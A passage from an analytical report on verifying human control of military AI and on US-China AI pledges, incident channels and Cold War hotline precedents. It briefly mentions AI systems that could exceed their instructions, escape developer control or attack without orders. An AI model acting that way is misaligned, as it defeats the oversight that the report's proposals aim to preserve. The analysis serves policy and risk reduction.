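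A state could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular AI model produced a particular recommendation, without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single output from Llama-13B, a fairly small language model. At that speed, proving 1,000 target recommendations would take over nine days on one processor, or less than a day on ten. That is too slow for use during an attack but fast enough for an inquiry afterwards. The proof would show what the model recommended, but not whether anybody read the recommendation before approving it.

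### Methods designed for data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of very large models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes gathering AI chips into declared facilities, where monitors could check how their owners used them or confirm that they were switched off. According to the paper, this would be straightforward for large data centres, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

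These plans assume that AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place, but a drone may need only one small chip and can be kept in a shed. Counting chips also measures only how much computing a country can do, so it can't show whether a person approves the country's attacks.

The methods might be more useful for decision-support software that runs in data centres. Suppose two rivals agreed that their targeting systems would send nothing to a weapon without a signed human approval. Secure chips in the data centre could report whether the approved software was running. But Daley warns that a series of reports can reveal more than any single one. A rival might infer from a sudden rise in activity at a military data centre that an attack was coming.

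Daley's main proposal is "filterability", which means designing a monitoring channel that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. For a targeting system, the channel could report once a day that every order carried an approval, without giving the number of orders. Daley concedes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks only in small tasks, not under attack by a hostile government.

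### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it shows | How a state could fake it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Official policy | Ignore it or use secret exceptions | Very little |
| Legal review and testing procedures | Whether anyone examines human control | Publish good rules and skip them | Standards and some limits of the weapon |
| Incident statistics | How often operators refuse and systems fail | Invent or omit cases | Scale of use and reliability |
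| Observed exercises | That enough trained operators and consoles exist | Turn on human approval for the day | Tactics and reaction times |
| Joint testing standards | That a method can work | Use a different system in war | Engineers' skills and methods |
| Third-party inspection | Which parts the AI controls | Hide weapons or change them later | Design details and locations |
| Giving up autonomous hardware | That these weapons need an operator | Keep other weapons in secret | Vulnerability to jamming or cable breaks |
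| Information barrier or zero-knowledge comparison | That an item or result matches an agreed one | Corrupt the reference or the equipment | Little, if the equipment works |
| Attestation | Which program a computer loaded | Add a second computer or steal the key | Activity patterns, and perhaps the code |

The measures are stronger in combination, because a state would have to fake several things at once. A state could reasonably combine published doctrine, observed exercises and inspection of a firing gate. A rival could then check whether operators followed the published rule and whether the equipment enforced it, without seeing how the weapon recognises its targets.

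### Is partial evidence worth having?

Sceptics can point out that a determined state could fake every measure in the table. Altmann reports that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation. Proof that a person formally approves the model's advice would not remove that danger.

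The sceptics are right that a state can't prove its human control with certainty, but a government in a crisis has to act on probabilities, and imperfect evidence can change them, as it can after an accident. Suppose an exercise that would be fairly easy to fake raises a rival's estimate that a state's drones wait for human approval from 50 to 60 per cent. Later the rival recovers several crashed drones and finds no AI chip in any of them. If that finding is 80 per cent likely with human control and 10 per cent likely without it, the estimate rises to 92 per cent. The increase should be smaller if one deception could explain both observations, for example if the state kept its autonomous drones at home.

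Even a modest drop in the estimated chance of attack can change a government's decision. In an earlier example, a government with vulnerable forces did better to wait if it thought the chance of a real attack was below 25 per cent. Suppose it sees drones approaching its border and puts that chance at 30 per cent, partly because it fears their software might attack without orders. If evidence of human control lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, it should wait.

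How much doubt a government will tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often an earthquake might look like a test, but they could not say how much risk either government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley worries that in AI talks, too, opponents could present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is worthless.

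Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals may each want the other to keep people in control, even if they distrust those people, because fully autonomous forces could be more dangerous. If so, both have a reason to exchange evidence of human control. They would have to do this in peacetime, since exercises and inspections take weeks to arrange and a state is least likely to open its bases when it fears an attack.

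## What have governments agreed, and would it help in a crisis?

Many governments have promised to keep people in control of military AI, but no existing agreement would reliably stop a crisis. The promises mostly concern who gives the final order. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but by early December neither had published any rules for it. Older hotlines and rules for military encounters reduced the danger when both sides wanted them to work. China and the United States already have such hotlines and rules, but Chinese officials have refused calls after serious incidents.

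### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement appeared in official accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty, and neither government explained what it meant by "control" or how it would show that it was keeping the promise.

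The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not early warning, intelligence or the drafting of options. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would therefore not have broken it.

The United States, Britain and France had gone somewhat further in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, since an officer who reads a summary written by software is involved.

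In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that any AI in their nuclear command systems would stay under human control and would not initiate a decision to use the weapons. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have the most nuclear weapons, voted against it.

Russia does not appear to have made a pledge like the one in Lima. It had an opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, but the dialogue would be an obvious place to raise it.

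### Wider declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to train users to guard against automation bias, to make systems auditable by their own defence staff, and to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

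These are sensible measures for preventing accidents, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not require a state to tell anyone when an accident happens. A February 2023 draft contained the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which was left out of the final version.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began with wider support. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the nuclear promise. About 60 countries supported it, including the United States but not China. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits may still help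 smaller participating states write better rules, but they have become less relevant to a crisis between the largest powers.

Governments have also spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

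The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Even a strong text would probably cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It would not cover software that recommends a strike to a commander, and it would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

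The proposal for an incident channel came out of trade talks. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the discussion excluded chip export controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed.

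The table compares the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the American fact sheet, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries "established" it |
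| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. This is probably only a difference of vocabulary, though it could matter if someone later argued that a simple targeting program was not "super intelligence" and that its failures therefore did not have to be raised through the channel.

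A more important difference concerns human control. China's account of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent misuse. The American passage on the dialogue includes no such principle. But China's sentence covers all AI and specifies no military decision, so it would be hard to say what would violate it.

Neither text defines an incident, which could be a model escaping its developer's control, a cyberattack by criminals using AI, or a drone firing across a border. Bessent has spoken of quick warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in the November AI dialogue?"), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television,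 refers to models that go out of control or escape. Both descriptions fit a failure at an AI company better than a failure in a weapon.

The Chinese list deals with military crises separately, adding after its eight points that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If an AI-guided drone fired by mistake, officials might not know whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both. Using both would be safest, as long as the messages were consistent.

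Lonergan classifies the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it would not limit either country's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. That seems right, and it probably explains why the two governments could agree so quickly. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

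### Did the November talks settle anything?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there appears to be no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue. IANS had suggested in September that the planned "exchange" might be the leaders' meeting itself. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US and China discuss next on AI?") still described the next session as set for that month. Officials may have met privately or missed their deadline.

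According to 玉渊谭天, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short in September and that the US and China had left the specific problems until November. These included how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if one side failed to report an incident. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?").

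Bessent's expectations were less specific. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 20 November, after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the full remark, in which Bessent used "SI" for AI.

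This would be a larger commitment than the one in Lima because it also covers conventional war, but it is much vaguer. The first half of Bessent's sentence covers "any" military decision, but the second half covers only "major" actions. If the weaker version is the real agreement, one person could satisfy it by approving a campaign at the start and letting software choose 1,000 targets. It would also leave out small actions that could start a flash war, such as jamming a radio link or shooting down a drone.

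China has not publicly confirmed a military agreement. Its account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it describes an appeal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two leaders. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

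The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) does not mention AI or a finished memorandum. So by early December, the public still did not know what would trigger an alert, who would receive it, or whether the channel covered military incidents.

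### Would anybody answer?

The most famous precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate carefully and a record of the other's exact words.

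The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft from the Sixth Fleet towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet ships were watching the fleet and might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Ideally, governments would use an AI incident channel in the same way, to explain an alarming event before the other side decides what it means.

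Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

The closest precedent for an AI channel is probably a 2013 agreement that let the United States and Russia send warnings about cyber incidents through their continuously staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. In October 2016, the Obama administration used this system to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but it is unclear whether the warning changed what Russia did.

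American officials have sometimes struggled to get any message through to China. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats in Beijing spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer.

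The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but it has not ensured that they talk in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

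In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the structure of the Chinese system. She says junior officers have no authority to act on their own, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

A delay like that would defeat the purpose of an AI channel. Suppose an American drone malfunctions and destroys a Chinese radar post, and Chinese commanders will decide within an hour how to respond. Washington needs 20 minutes to learn what happened, 15 to agree on a message and five to send it. That leaves 20 minutes for a Chinese duty officer to get the message to the commanders. This is enough if the officer is allowed to forward it immediately, but not if someone senior must first decide whether China is willing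 to receive it.

Chinese leaders do sometimes talk during a crisis. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by telephone and told him that none was coming. He reached Li again in January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol. But both calls concerned fears about what the United States might do. An AI accident would be much more like the incidents of 2001 and 2023, when each government blamed the other for something that had already happened.

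A written alert might therefore work better than a telephone call. China could receive it without appearing to negotiate, and its commanders could read it before its leaders had decided how to reply.

### Rules for encounters between machines

Some Cold War agreements were designed to prevent incidents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred crews from simulating attacks, firing objects towards passing ships or shining searchlights at another ship's bridge. It also required warnings about dangerous activities and a yearly meeting between the two navies.

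By the usual American estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. In 1985, Navy Secretary John Lehman said they were "way down". The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but relations were also improving in the early 1970s, and there was no comparable pair of navies without an agreement to measure against. The agreement also could not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as the one in 1988 when Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

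China and the United States have copied much of this, with worse results. They set up maritime safety talks in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules had not changed, so the number of dangerous intercepts probably depended more on what leaders wanted than on the rules.

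Bad relations have also disrupted the talks themselves. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Part of the difficulty is that American officials want safer encounters, while China wants American forces to stay further away. Some Chinese officials compare safety measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, a version of RAND's warning that confidence-building measures can encourage the behaviour they are meant to make safe.

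In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas.

Behaviour in an encounter is much easier to check than software, because the other side can see whether a drone turned away. An agreement on such behaviour would not require anyone to reveal code. It also would not depend on officers in a distant capital answering the telephone, because the rules would already be programmed into the drones.

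But rules for software need more precision than rules for sailors. The 1972 agreement required ships following one another to "remain well clear", and captains could judge what that meant. Software needs a specific distance. If two drones must stay a kilometre apart and fly towards each other at 50 metres a second each, they close that distance in ten seconds, so they need to begin turning well before the limit. A rival could also exploit a precise rule by using its own drones to push the other side's out of an area. A state might accept that risk in peacetime to avoid collisions, and suspend the rule in a war.

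Autonomy would remove some of the discretion that let crews defy the old rules. A Chinese pilot who flies too close to an American plane may be showing off, as American officials believed the pilot who died in 2001 was doing. A drone would not do this unless somebody had programmed or ordered it to. A dangerous approach by a drone would look more deliberate, so a real malfunction might be harder to excuse.

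### The warning before the decision

A more basic weakness of the nuclear pledges is that a leader can be free to decide but mistaken about the situation. Peter Rautenbach argued this in *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe for nuclear weapons* (2023). Lonergan likewise warns that integrating AI into military capabilities and decisions creates new risks for the two countries, even if neither lets a machine control the use of nuclear weapons.

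The Lima pledge would have made no difference in the false alarm that almost reached President Carter, because a person controlled American nuclear weapons throughout and the error was in the warning.

The pledges still have some value because they rule out a system that launches on its own and may reassure a rival that fears one. Baptista and Chen report that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers human control an important point of agreement between the two countries, even though both show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The pledges place almost no limits on that deeper integration.

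Two experts in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have suggested more specific commitments. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China cannot use the same term for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

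Melanie Sisson of Brookings would require a human to initiate any AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not know whether its rival had ordered the attack. Sisson's rule would make accidental attacks less likely, but it would not help the victim tell whether an attack had been ordered. A person who approves an intrusion may also not foresee where the code will spread, so the rule would need to limit what the code can do after its release.

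Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category is especially useful because a government will often know that something has gone wrong well before it knows why. India might have avoided two days of silence in 2022 if it could have told Pakistan just that it had lost a missile and was investigating.

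Neither China nor the United States has publicly endorsed these proposals. China would find it easier to assign responsibility, since its foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility, and a treasury secretary has led the talks.

None of the proposals fully deals with warning and advice. One rule that did might bar governments from treating an AI system's report of an attack as confirmed until people have checked it against a sensor or source the system did not process. Another might require officials to tell leaders which parts of a briefing came from AI. A rival could not easily verify compliance with either rule, but a state would benefit from following both even if its rival did not. Unlike a promise about the final order, these rules would have addressed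 the causes of several past errors.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed that nuclear powers commit to strict human control of nuclear launches and agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The second commitment would be easier to observe. Russia would be the hardest to persuade, because it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The United States and China could agree between themselves to the ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, though it would do nothing about false warnings.

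The two governments could base the threshold for using the incident channel on what the other side might see and misunderstand. A threshold based on deaths or damage would exclude a case where an AI system jammed radar by mistake and harmed nobody, even though the country whose radar failed might think an attack was about to begin. The governments would also need to name duty officers who could send and forward alerts without asking permission.

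Regular tests would show whether those officers were really there. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature. China and the United States could begin with a weekly test in which one side reports an invented incident and the other has ten minutes to acknowledge it. Each message would need to be clearly marked as a test, because in 1979 NORAD's warning displays showed test data as a real Soviet attack.
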